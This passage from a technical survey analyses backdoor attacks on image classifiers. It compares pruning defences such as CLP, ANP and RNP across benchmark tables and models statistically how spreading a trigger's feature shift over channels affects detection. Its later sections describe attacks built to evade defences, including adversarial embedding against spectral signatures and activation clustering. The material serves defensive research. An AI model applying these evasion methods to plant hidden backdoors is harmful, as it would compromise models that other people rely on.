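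According to Li, Jiang and Yi, fine-pruning and pre-activation pruning rely on the assumption that hardly any filter serves both the clean task and the backdoor. They tested this assumption on six attacks by removing single filters and measuring how the network's error changed on clean and triggered images. Removing some filters increased both errors. Pruning these hybrid filters weakens the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy.

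### Channel Lipschitzness Pruning

Zheng and colleagues proposed a substitute for TAC that requires no images. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A channel with a constant of 9 can't change by more than 9 when the image changes by a distance of 1.

Computing this constant exactly is hard, but multiplying the layers' individual limits gives an upper bound. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it is

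$$L_k^{(l)}\;\le\;\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert .$$

Here $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, and $w_k^{(l)}$ is the part of layer $l$'s matrix that produces channel $k$. The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds no factor. If two earlier layers can stretch a change by at most 2 and 3, and the channel's own weights by at most 1.5, the bound is 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9.

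The definition of $L_k$ implies that, for each image, the trigger changes the channel by at most $L_k$ times the distance between the clean and triggered images. TAC averages this change over images, so it is at most $L_k$ times the average size of the trigger's change to the image. A small trigger can therefore produce a large TAC only in a channel with a large $L_k$. A channel with a large $L_k$ can still have a small TAC, because it can be very sensitive to something unrelated to the trigger.

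The link between the bound and TAC is therefore an empirical question. Zheng and colleagues plotted the bound against TAC in each layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and found a strong correlation. Most of the channels with extremely high TAC also had abnormally high bounds.

Their defence, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), simplifies the calculation. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so CLP drops it and compares only the channels' own weights. Treating a convolution as one large matrix would take too much memory, so CLP rearranges each filter into a small matrix and measures the most that matrix can stretch a vector. This approximation can fall below the true value. For example, a 3-by-3 filter of ones scores 3 but multiplies a uniform image by 9.

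CLP also merges batch normalisation into the convolution before it, so a channel can score high because its weights are large or because its stored variance is small.

Finally, CLP prunes every channel whose score is more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean for its layer. Zheng and colleagues used $u=3$ for CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. The computation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

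In the original experiments, the defence reduced the average ASR across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR dropped from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The defence also worked at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with an ASR of about 10% in the worst case.

The values of $u$ that worked depended on the attack and the network. Any value from 3 to 5 worked well for an attack that blends a pattern into the picture, but the range was much narrower for a clean-label attack. For the VGG-16 architecture, the best value was about 9, which did not work for the other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general.

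### An outlier cut in numbers

The cut depends on how concentrated the backdoor is. In an invented example, a layer has 512 channels, of which 12 carry the backdoor. Those 12 score 2.0, and the others score about 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 12 high scores raise the layer's mean to 1.02 and its standard deviation to 0.18. With $u=3$ the cut is about 1.57, so CLP prunes all 12 backdoor channels and almost certainly no others.

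If 256 backdoor channels share the total excess of 12 points, each rises by only 0.047, less than half the normal standard deviation. The mean is the same as before, but the standard deviation is now 0.103 and the cut is about 1.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one channel in the layer will exceed the cut on average. Lowering $u$ to 2 would catch about 9 of the 256 backdoor channels, along with about 3 ordinary ones.

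The example assumes that spreading the trigger shift also spreads the excess in the score. Even if each backdoor channel kept its high score, a cut based on the mean and standard deviation could miss them all, because the outliers raise both. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie $u$ or more standard deviations above their mean. For $u=3$ that is a tenth, or 51 channels out of 512. In the example, CLP would still catch 46 channels that score exactly 2.0, but with 47 the cut would rise above 2.0 and CLP would catch none. A defender can avoid this problem by using the median and a measure of spread based on it, but this would not help detect the 256 small increases, which can't be distinguished from the normal variation between channels.

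### How the scores hold up in later tests

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these defences against the same six attacks. The defender had 5% of the training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average ASR and clean accuracy for ResNet-18, in percent. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

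| Defence | CIFAR-10: ASR / accuracy | GTSRB: ASR / accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 94 | 99 / 94 | 100 / 62 |
| Fine-pruning | 20 / 93 | 65 / 95 | 33 / 58 |
| CLP | 29 / 76 | 52 / 81 | 2 / 53 |
| ANP | 49 / 90 | 59 / 84 | 81 / 37 |
| RNP | 63 / 94 | 14 / 88 | 11 / 54 |

None of the four defences is reliable across all three datasets. Fine-pruning, the oldest, has the lowest average ASR on CIFAR-10, but it also fine-tunes the network for 50 rounds, while the other three only prune. The averages also combine near-total successes with near-total failures. On CIFAR-10, ANP left an ASR below 3% for three attacks and above 90% for the other three.

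CLP's worst result was on the warping attack WaNet. Zheng and colleagues had reported a clean accuracy of 94.06% and an ASR of 0.56% after pruning. Iwahana and colleagues used the same dataset, architecture and value of $u$, but measured a clean accuracy of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so the pruned network probably assigned almost every image to the target class, with or without the trigger. On a deeper network, ResNet-50, the average accuracy after CLP was 50%.

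Other failures may be partly due to the settings. RNP left four of the six CIFAR-10 attacks with an ASR above 87% and clean accuracy within half a point of its original value, which suggests it pruned too little. Iwahana and colleagues used one fixed threshold per dataset, whereas RNP's default is to keep pruning until accuracy drops. For Tiny ImageNet they ran CLP with $u=3$ instead of the original 5, which may explain why accuracy fell so much more than in the first tests.

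Results for the same defence and attack vary widely between research teams. The next table shows the ASR (in percent) remaining after each defence against Blend on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The columns are, in order, the tests by Wu and Wang; Zheng and colleagues; Li, Lyu and colleagues; Li, Jiang and Yi; and Iwahana and colleagues.

| Defence | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
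| Fine-pruning | 65.4 | 3.2 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 14.0 |
| ANP | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 91.1 |
| CLP | – | 1.9 | – | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| RNP | – | – | 0.3 | 1.3 | 89.1 |

The teams' blended patterns and training schedules differed. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 teams also tuned competing defences for the best performance. A real defender can't do this, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger, so the 2025 figures are a better guide to what a defender would get in practice. Tuning can't explain the whole gap, however, since Wu and Wang used one setting for all six of their attacks. Every team was also presenting its own new defence, and had some reason to show the older ones at a disadvantage.

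Even before 2025, these scores worked poorly against some attacks. Li, Jiang and Yi found that the ASR was still 59% to 66% after CLP for FC, DFST and LIRA, three attacks that shape the network's features more directly than BadNets does. Iwahana and colleagues, by contrast, measured an ASR of only 3.9% for LIRA after CLP, though clean accuracy fell by almost six points.

Iwahana and colleagues also compared the channels the defences select with the true TAC ranking in the latent representation. RNP's choices matched the ranking fairly well on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but poorly on Tiny ImageNet. They then developed their own estimate of TAC, which followed the true values more closely than any of the older scores. When they used it to prune a fixed share of the channels, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 46%. Pruning by true TAC had worked much better for Xu and colleagues in 2025, but they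 knew the trigger and could try different thresholds until the ASR fell.

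## What spreading a shift over many channels does to a statistical test

In experiments on real networks, a defence can fail because of its threshold, its training settings, the attack or the spreading of the trigger shift. A simple statistical model isolates the effect of spreading. It treats each channel's normal variation as random noise and the trigger as a fixed shift added to that noise, so we can calculate how often a given test will detect the trigger.

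### A model with unit noise

The vector $x$ has one entry for each of the $d$ channels of an image's latent representation. Each entry is the channel's value minus its mean over clean images of the same class, divided by its standard deviation over those images. In the model, the entries of $x$ for a clean image are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger adds the same vector $\delta$ to every image's $x$. An entry of 2 in $\delta$ means that the trigger raises that channel by two standard deviations.

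The final layer limits how small the shift can be. Let $w$ be the target class's weights minus those of the image's true class, rescaled to the new units. If the true class leads by a margin $m$, the trigger changes the prediction only if

$$w\cdot\delta\ge m .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\delta$ is at most $|w|\,|\delta|$, with equality only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The smallest sufficient shift is therefore $\delta=(m/|w|^2)\,w$, with length $m/|w|$. An attacker who uses only channel $k$ needs a shift of length $m/|w_k|$. When all 512 weight differences are equal, the one-channel shift is $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6, times as long as the spread one. In that case, spreading reduces both the length of the shift and its largest component.

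Backdoor training may make $w$ large in only one channel. In that case, the smallest shift is concentrated in that channel, so a concentrated backdoor can be efficient.

The classifier's accuracy also limits how small the shift can be. In the model, the true class's lead varies between clean images with standard deviation $|w|$. If the classifier mistakes 1% of clean images for the target class, the average lead is 2.33 standard deviations. To reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%, the trigger must overcome this average lead plus another 2.33 standard deviations, because some images have larger leads. The shift must therefore have a length of at least 4.65, however the attacker distributes it across the channels.

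The examples below use $d=512$ and $|\delta|=8$, and vary only the number of channels that share the shift. At best, a shift of this length allows the classifier to make about one such error in 30,000 clean images while the attack fails about equally rarely.

### Four tests on a single image

The simplest channel-wise test uses the largest absolute value among the channels. With 512 channels, even a clean image has some large values by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the approximate threshold for many channels as $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, which is 3.53 for 512 channels. This approximation is a little low at this size. About 19% of clean images have a channel whose absolute value exceeds 3.53, and a defender who wants false alarms on only 1% of clean images needs a threshold of 4.27.

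A shift of 8 in one channel is far above either threshold. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 512 channels, each channel moves by $8/\sqrt{512}=0.35$, about a third of its normal standard deviation. This is too small to reveal the trigger in any single channel, and with the threshold at 4.27 the test catches only 2% of triggered images.

A joint test can instead sum the squared values of all the channels. On clean images, this sum has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, which are 512 and 32 here. The trigger raises the mean by $|\delta|^2=64$, or two standard deviations, whether all 64 comes from one channel or each channel contributes 0.125. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this test catches about 35% of triggered images.

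If the defender knows the direction of the shift, they can project $x$ onto it. Let $u=\delta/|\delta|$. Then $u\cdot x$ has mean 0 on clean images and mean 8 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. When the shift is spread evenly, the projection combines 512 small shifts, with signs matched so that they add rather than cancel. Their sum is 512 times the shift in one channel, while the noise in the sum is only $\sqrt{512}$ times the noise in one channel.

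The table gives the share of triggered images that each test catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of clean images.

| Shift of length 8 | Largest channel | Sum of squares | Projection on the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in one channel | over 99.9% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 2 in each of 16 channels | 18% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 0.35 in each of 512 channels | 2% | 35% | over 99.9% |

The projection needs a direction at least roughly aligned with the shift. If the angle between the two is $\theta$, the signal falls to $8\cos\theta$. A direction 60 degrees off still gives a signal of 4, but a random direction in 512 dimensions typically gives 0.35, the same as looking at one channel of the evenly spread shift.

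If the trigger raises every channel, a defender guessing the direction of the shift can do better than a random guess by adding the channel values, which is the same as projecting on the direction that weights all channels equally. The shifts cancel in this sum if the trigger raises half the channels and lowers the other half by the same amount.

Higher criticism is a test for shifts that are weak and affect a few channels. Donoho and Jin developed it from an idea in the statistician John Tukey's 1976 course notes. Tukey imagined a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The test compares the number of large values with the number expected by chance. For a cut-off $c$, let $p(c)$ be the probability that a clean channel exceeds it in absolute value, and $F(c)$ the share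 of the image's channels that do. The statistic is

$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_c\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(F(c)-p(c)\big)}{\sqrt{p(c)\,(1-p(c))}} .$$

With the shift of 2 in each of 16 channels, about 3.9 of the 512 channels exceed 3 in absolute value on a triggered image, compared with about 1.4 on a clean one, an excess of 2.1 standard deviations. The count can be too high even if no single channel is unusual. Donoho and Jin show that for the weakest shifts the most informative cut-off is twice the size of the shift, because raising the cut-off excludes clean values faster than triggered ones.

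*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the channel-wise tests with the sum of squares as the number of variables $d$ grows. When the shift affects more than about $\sqrt d$ channels, the sum of squares is essentially the best test. Below that, higher criticism is best, and the test based on the largest channel does equally well only when fewer than about $d^{1/4}$ channels shift. For 512 channels, these thresholds are about 23 and 5.

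These boundaries are only rough at 512 channels. For a shift in a single channel to be detectable, its size must be of order $d^{1/4}$ with the sum of squares and $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ with the largest-channel test. These thresholds are 32 and 5.3 with a million channels, but 4.8 and 3.5 with 512. Higher criticism also converges slowly. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, the signal was still below the theoretical threshold with ten billion tests, although theory guarantees eventual detection. For the 16-channel shift above, higher criticism's excess of 2.1 is hardly better than that of the sum of squares, and for an evenly spread shift with mixed signs its excess is only about 1.6.

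### Averaging over triggered images

A defender with several triggered images can average their representations. Averaging 100 images keeps the shift $\delta$ but reduces the noise to a tenth, so the shift has length 80 in units of the reduced noise. The sum of squares rises by $80^2/32=200$ standard deviations, compared with 2 for one image.

The figure of 200 holds only if the defender knows the clean mean exactly. If the defender estimates it from 500 clean images, the estimate adds noise and the figure drops to about 167.

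Averaging makes even an evenly spread shift detectable in individual channels. Each channel's shift of 0.35 is now 3.5 standard deviations, and about half of the 512 channels exceed the 3.53 threshold. Spreading therefore protects a backdoor against channel-wise tests only while the defender has few triggered images or cannot tell which images are triggered. To average this way, defenders must already have isolated a suspicious group of images or reconstructed a trigger that they can add to clean ones.

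### Rotated coordinates and correlated channels

The sum of squares is the squared distance from the clean mean, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change it. The projection also stays the same if the defender rotates the direction projected onto along with the data. The largest channel value and the higher criticism statistic depend on the coordinates, because a rotation can turn 512 shifts of 0.35 into one shift of 8, or the reverse.

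A test that depends on the choice of coordinates can detect a shift very well when the shift is concentrated in a few of them, but less well when it is spread out. Arias-Castro and colleagues note that, among all tests, the sum of squares has the highest guaranteed detection rate against shifts of at least a given length. An attacker who can choose any direction for a shift of length 8 can therefore hold any single-image test with 1% false alarms to a detection rate of about 35%, unless the defender knows something about the direction.

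Real channels are correlated, so two shifts of the same length can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Suppose two channels each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.9. On clean images they usually rise and fall together. A trigger that raises both by 1 therefore produces an ordinary-looking pair of values, while one that raises the first and lowers the second by 1 produces a rare pair. The trigger-activated change (TAC) is 1 in both channels for either trigger, so it doesn't distinguish them.

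To account for this, statisticians transform the data so that the channels become uncorrelated with unit variance, a step called whitening. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean channels, whitening multiplies $x$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and gives the shift a length of

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

In the example, both shifts have length 1.41 before whitening. After whitening, the shift that follows the correlation has length 1.03, and the shift that goes against it has length 4.47. The best projection for detecting a known shift $\delta$ is along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives less weight to directions where normal variation is large.

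For a shift in a single channel, whitening can only help the defender. A shift of 1 in one of the two correlated channels has a whitened length of 2.29, because the other channel predicts what the shifted channel's value should have been. Hall and Jin (2009), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, prove more generally that independent noise is the hardest case for detecting shifts in a few coordinates, provided the test uses the correlations. Ordinary higher criticism ignores them, and shuffling the channels would not change its value.

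Whitening can shorten a spread shift that follows directions in which the features already vary, an advantage of spreading that counting channels does not reveal. This advantage is limited because the target class must still score highest. The shortest whitened shift that moves the lead by $m$ has length $m/\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$, where the denominator is the standard deviation of the lead on clean images. The minimum of 4.65 for 1% errors and a 99% ASR therefore holds for correlated channels too.

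Seddik and Seddik's model of poisoned training contains the same trade-off. At a given poisoning rate, the attack's success depends on the trigger's length after whitening. In their experiments, they hid the trigger along the direction in which images of a class vary most. They say this makes the attack easier, but their formula implies the opposite. Whitening shrinks a trigger most along that direction, so the attacker needs a larger original trigger to succeed as often.

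Whitening requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 channels. With 500 clean images, a common number in published tests, the estimated matrix has no inverse because 500 images cannot vary in all 512 directions. The defender has to simplify the estimate, for example by assuming that weak correlations are zero, or collect more images.

### Triggered images in an unlabelled mixture

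A defender who inspects a training set has many triggered images but does not know which ones they are. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ images contains the trigger. Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, study mixtures of two groups that differ only in their means. In the present notation, and with unit noise, the covariance matrix of such a mixture is

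$$I+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

The variance is $1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)|\delta|^2$ along $\delta$ and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The extra variance depends on the length of the shift, not on how many channels it spans.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a dataset varies most. The variance along that direction is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. Even in pure noise with variance 1 in each channel, this eigenvalue is above 1 because some directions vary more than others by chance. With $d$ channels and $n$ images, it is close to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with 512 channels $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.32 and the largest eigenvalue in pure noise is about 1.74.

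The trigger's extra variance stands out only if it exceeds a threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved for complex-valued Gaussian data that the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest when the extra variance is above $\sqrt{d/n}$. Below that threshold, the largest eigenvalue ends up where it would be in pure noise. They conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data, and Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for a broad class of real and complex data, including non-Gaussian data.

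*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) analyzes a fixed pattern added to random noise, a model that directly fits a mixture of clean and triggered images. It also gives formulas for how closely the direction found by principal component analysis matches the true one. The table applies the paper's formulas to a shift of length 8 among 5,000 images. A cosine of 1 means a perfect match.

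| Triggered images | Extra variance along $\delta$ | Largest eigenvalue | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (5%) | 3.04 | 4.18 | 0.98 |
| 100 (2%) | 1.25 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| 50 (1%) | 0.63 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 25 (0.5%) | 0.318 | 1.74 | 0 |

When 5% of the images are triggered, the extra variance is almost ten times the threshold. The defender can then find a direction close to the true one and project each image onto it, and the triggered images stand out by about 7.8 standard deviations. Spectral signatures, a defence for poisoned training sets, builds on this effect. At 0.5%, the extra variance is just below the threshold of 0.32, and the direction with the most variance is unrelated to the trigger. A shorter shift requires more triggered images to reach the threshold, about 75 of the 5,000 at the minimum length of 4.65 compared with about 25 at a length of 8.

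The formulas describe the limit of very large datasets, but they are also accurate for much smaller ones. Baik and Silverstein simulated Gaussian data with 100 variables and 200 samples, and observed a largest eigenvalue of 4.66, compared with the theoretical value of 4.67.

A concentrated shift is easier to find in the same mixture. The defender can estimate the variance of each channel separately, with a standard error of about 0.02 for 5,000 clean images. At $\varepsilon=0.5\%$, a one-channel shift of 8 raises that channel's variance by 0.318, or 16 standard errors. An evenly spread shift raises each channel's variance by only 0.0006, which is undetectable, and even at $\varepsilon=5\%$ the rise is only 0.3 standard errors. Spreading therefore gives the attacker some advantage against joint tests, because a defender who must search for the direction of the shift needs more triggered images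 than one who only has to check 512 channels.

Verzelen and Arias-Castro find a similar division among tests that are practical to compute. They use the largest channel variance when the shift affects fewer than about $\sqrt{d/\ln d}$ channels, which is about nine when $d = 512$, and the largest eigenvalue when it affects more. Sparse principal component analysis, which searches for directions that involve only a few channels, can detect weaker shifts but may take far more computation.

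A trigger below the threshold can still be detected some of the time. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, show that the largest eigenvalue alone then carries no information, but small changes across all the eigenvalues still do. Their formula gives the highest detection rate that any eigenvalue-based test can reach when the overall noise level is unknown. This maximum is 38% for the extra variance of 0.318 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the share of triggered images halves again, to 0.25%, it falls to less than 7%, barely above the false-alarm rate. The formula assumes Gaussian data with one direction of extra variance, so it leaves out any further evidence from the shape of a two-group mixture.

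### How far the Gaussian model carries over

In this model, spreading a shift of fixed length over many channels makes it hard to detect with tests that look for one unusual channel in one image, but does not change the sum of squares or the projection onto the shift's direction. Joint tests can therefore still detect the shift, but they need either its direction or enough triggered images to find it. This conclusion depends on assumptions about the noise, the clean covariance and the shift.

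Real channel values are never negative, and may be close to zero for most images and large for a few. Suppose each channel followed an exponential distribution, which has a much longer upper tail than a Gaussian. The largest of 512 clean channels would then typically be more than 5 standard deviations above its mean, instead of about 3. The standard deviation of the sum of squares across clean images would also double, so a shift of length 8 would raise the sum by one standard deviation instead of two. A defender can set the thresholds from clean images instead of the Gaussian formulas, but the tests still lose some power.

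The unit-noise calculation for the mixture also assumes that the defender knows the clean covariance. Without it, high variance in one direction is weak evidence of a backdoor, because natural differences between images also produce it. If the clean channels are Gaussian with an unknown covariance, the defender cannot detect the trigger from the mixture's covariance, because a clean dataset could have the same covariance. The defender then has to look at the shape of the distribution, for instance whether a small group of images lies far to one side. Verzelen and Arias-Castro show that this requires a stronger signal, and the near-optimal tests they propose are very hard to compute even for a moderate number of channels.

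The model also assumes that the trigger shifts every image by the same vector. If each shift had length 8 but an independent random direction, averaging 100 images would put the sum of squares only about 2 standard deviations above its clean mean, instead of 200. At $\varepsilon=5\%$, the triggered images would add only about 0.006 to the variance in any direction. But an attacker cannot make the shifts completely independent, because each must raise the score of the same target class. For images of one true class, every successful shift must have a component of at least $m/|w|$ along $w$, where $m$ is that image's margin.

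The defender knows $w$ from the final layer's weights, but projecting onto it measures little more than the network's score for the target class. Genuine images of that class also score highly, so a high projection is suspicious only if the defender knows that the image belongs to another class. Among images that carry the target label, the defender has to distinguish triggered images from genuine members of the class. If the average representation is $\mu_s$ for the source class and $\mu_t$ for the target class, a trigger with $\delta=\mu_t-\mu_s$ moves the source images' average exactly onto the target class's average. With the same noise in both classes, no test on the latent representation could distinguish the two groups, even with unlimited images and a shift confined to a few channels.

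## Attacks that spread the trigger in the image or blend it into normal features

In the Gaussian model, an attacker can make a trigger shift harder to detect by spreading it across more channels, making it smaller, or turning it towards directions in which clean images already vary. Published attacks try to do this by changing the image, the training procedure or the training data. The papers mostly report which defences failed and seldom measure the shift channel by channel, so the reader often has to infer how the attack changed it.

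### Triggers divided among colours

Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, hid a short binary message separately in an image's red, green and blue colour channels. In their N-to-N attack, each channel has its own target class, so the attacker chooses the wrong class by choosing which channel carries the message. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 93.0% for red, 95.1% for green and 94.0% for blue, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.3 points.

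In the N-to-One attack, all three colours lead to the same target class. Each poisoned training image carries the message in one colour, but the attacker uses all three at test time. The full trigger succeeded on 90.2% of CIFAR-10 images and a single colour on 24% to 25%. A single colour therefore works weakly, since a clean model would send at most about 10% of images to the target class, although Xue and colleagues describe the backdoor as inactive unless all three parts are present.

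Dividing a trigger among colours does not divide it among feature channels, because each first-layer filter adds up its results for the three colours. If the trigger adds $\tau_c$ to the grid of colour $c$, the output of filter $k$ changes by

$$\sum_{c\in\{R,G,B\}}w_{k,c}*\tau_c ,$$

where $w_{k,c}$ is the filter's window of weights for that colour and $*$ stands for sliding the window over the grid. A trigger in red alone can therefore change all 64 first-layer channels of a ResNet-18, and a trigger in all three colours may change only one.

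A single feature channel could carry the whole N-to-One backdoor. For example, each colour's part of the trigger might raise a filter's output by 2, while a fixed offset lowers it by 4. One part alone would then give −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, but all three together would give 2. Three channels could supply the shifts towards three different classes that the N-to-N attack needs. The success rates don't show which arrangement the networks learned.

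Xue and colleagues also report that their attack evades Neural Cleanse. For each class, this defence searches for the smallest image pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class, and it flags the model if the pattern for one class is exceptionally small. Because the defence measures patterns in the image, we can't infer from its failure how many feature channels respond to the trigger.

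### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, used a uniform colour shift as the trigger, adding the same three numbers to every pixel. They searched for a shift that a network learns easily and that keeps the picture looking natural. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR was 97.6%, and clean accuracy was 89.77%, compared with 90.05% without the attack. After JPEG compression, the ASR was still 96.9%, while the ASR of WaNet, a warping attack, fell to 13.1%.

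Jiang and colleagues argue that a patch affects a small number of neurons, whereas a colour shift affects most of them. They base this on an explanation in the paper that introduced WaNet, and they did not count the neurons. The arithmetic of the first layer gives a reason for doubt. If the trigger adds $t_c$ to every pixel of colour $c$, the output of filter $k$ changes, away from the picture's border, by

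$$\sum_{c}t_c\,S_{k,c},$$

where $S_{k,c}$ is the sum of the filter's weights for that colour. In a filter that detects edges, these weights often sum to roughly zero, so the filter hardly responds. A change to every pixel can thus leave many first-layer channels almost untouched. (The main experiments used a colour space that separates brightness from colour. A uniform shift there is not quite uniform in red, green and blue, and the cancellation is less exact.)

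Two of their tests concern the network's features. Fine-pruning did not remove the backdoor before clean accuracy had dropped by eight points, but a concentrated backdoor can also survive this defence. The other test used spectral signatures, a defence that flags images whose latent representations lie far out along the direction in which those representations vary most. Its scores for 500 triggered and 5,000 clean images overlapped.

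Spreading the shift over more channels cannot explain that overlap. In the unit-noise model, a shift of length 4.65, the shortest that gives an ASR of 99% in the earlier example, would add 1.8 to the variance along its direction, however many channels share it. That is about six times the detection threshold of 0.31. A more likely explanation is that real photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, for instance with lighting and colour, so the direction of greatest variance differs from the trigger's direction. Jiang and colleagues did not measure this either.

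The Blend attack mixes a fixed picture $T$ into the whole image:

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,T .$$

First-layer filters are linear, so each output changes by $\alpha$ times the difference between the filter's response to $T$ and its response to $x$. This change varies from image to image, unlike the change caused by a fixed additive pattern. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that Blend separated triggered from clean representations the least of six existing attacks. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group and is higher when the groups are further apart. Blend scored 0.26 and BadNets 0.47. But Li, Lyu and colleagues disabled Blend in 2023 by pruning 28 filters, so a pattern covering the whole image can still depend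 on a few channels.

### Faint triggers can stand out more

Xu and colleagues found that nearly invisible triggers such as WaNet's can stand out more in the network's features than visible ones. Doan, Lao and Li also report in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* that WaNet is detected by activation clustering, a defence that splits each class's representations into two groups.

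Xu and colleagues rely partly on two-dimensional plots, which distort distances. The plots also use a different poisoning rate for WaNet, because it hardly worked at the 0.5% used for the other attacks. But the pruning results support the same conclusion, with an average ASR across four pruning defences of 2.6% for WaNet and 33.9% for BadNets.

The final layer's arithmetic partly supports their conjecture that fainter triggers need more influential features. The shift needed to change the prediction depends on the classifier's margin and weights, not on how visible the trigger is. If one trigger changes the image by a distance of 4 and another by a distance of 1, the network must amplify the second change four times as much to produce the same shift.

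However, WaNet may not be a good example of a small change. In *DEFEAT*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured the difference between clean and triggered pictures for several attacks. Their figures imply that WaNet's mean squared pixel change was about 19% larger than BadNets' on CIFAR-10, smaller on traffic signs, and about twice as large on ImageNet. People can overlook the warp even when the total change is large, because it is smooth and follows the picture's content. The greater separation is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

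### Adversarial embedding

A supply-chain attacker can shape the features directly, by adding a term to the training objective. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained the classifier against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell triggered images from clean ones by their latent representations. The classifier's objective is

$$\min_\theta\;L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\lambda\,L_D\big(D(H_\theta(x)),B(x)\big).$$

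Here $L$ is the ordinary classification error, with triggered images labeled as the target class, and $H_\theta(x)$ is the latent representation. The discriminator $D$ predicts whether $x$ contains the trigger, $B(x)$ is the correct answer, and $L_D$ is the discriminator's error. The discriminator learns to reduce $L_D$ while the classifier learns to increase it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_D$ in the classifier's training.

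Taken literally, the objective cannot be met. A discriminator could label an image as triggered whenever the final layer assigns it to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier and a perfect attack, it would be right about all triggered images and 90% of clean ones. The attacker can at most make triggered images resemble clean images of the target class. In the Gaussian model, the ideal shift moves each source class onto the target class. This shift need not be short, and it may involve few channels or many.

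Tan and Shokri used a small white square in the corner as the trigger and tested two architectures on two datasets. In the table, values before each arrow are for an ordinary backdoor, and values after it are for an adversarially embedded one. The adjusted Rand index is 1 if clustering separates clean and poisoned images perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The ASR is measured on a new model that the defender trains after removing the suspicious images.

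| Network and dataset | Poisoned images missed by spectral signatures | ASR after spectral signatures | Rand index of activation clustering | ASR after activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% → 63% | 1% → 97% | 0.98 → 0.18 | 2% → 76% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1% → 69% | 0% → 90% | 1.00 → 0.27 | 0% → 91% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2% → 47% | 2% → 97% | 1.00 → 0.00 | 2% → 96% |
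| VGG, GTSRB | 1% → 54% | 0% → 90% | 1.00 → 0.64 | 1% → 74% |

Both defences failed, but clean and poisoned images could still sometimes be told apart. On the traffic signs, the spectral defence removed about 69% of the images labelled as the target class. Removing the same number at random would have left about 31% of the poisoned images, but the defence left 54% and 69% of them. The clean images must therefore have looked more unusual than the poisoned ones, and a defender who searched for the least unusual images might have done better.

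Both defences inspect training images, but the tests used the attacker's network to represent those images. A defender who has the images can train a network from scratch, without the extra term. The ordinary backdoors in the table correspond to that case, and spectral signatures missed at most 2.4% of their poisoned images. The attack is more dangerous to someone who trusts the features of a model they were given.

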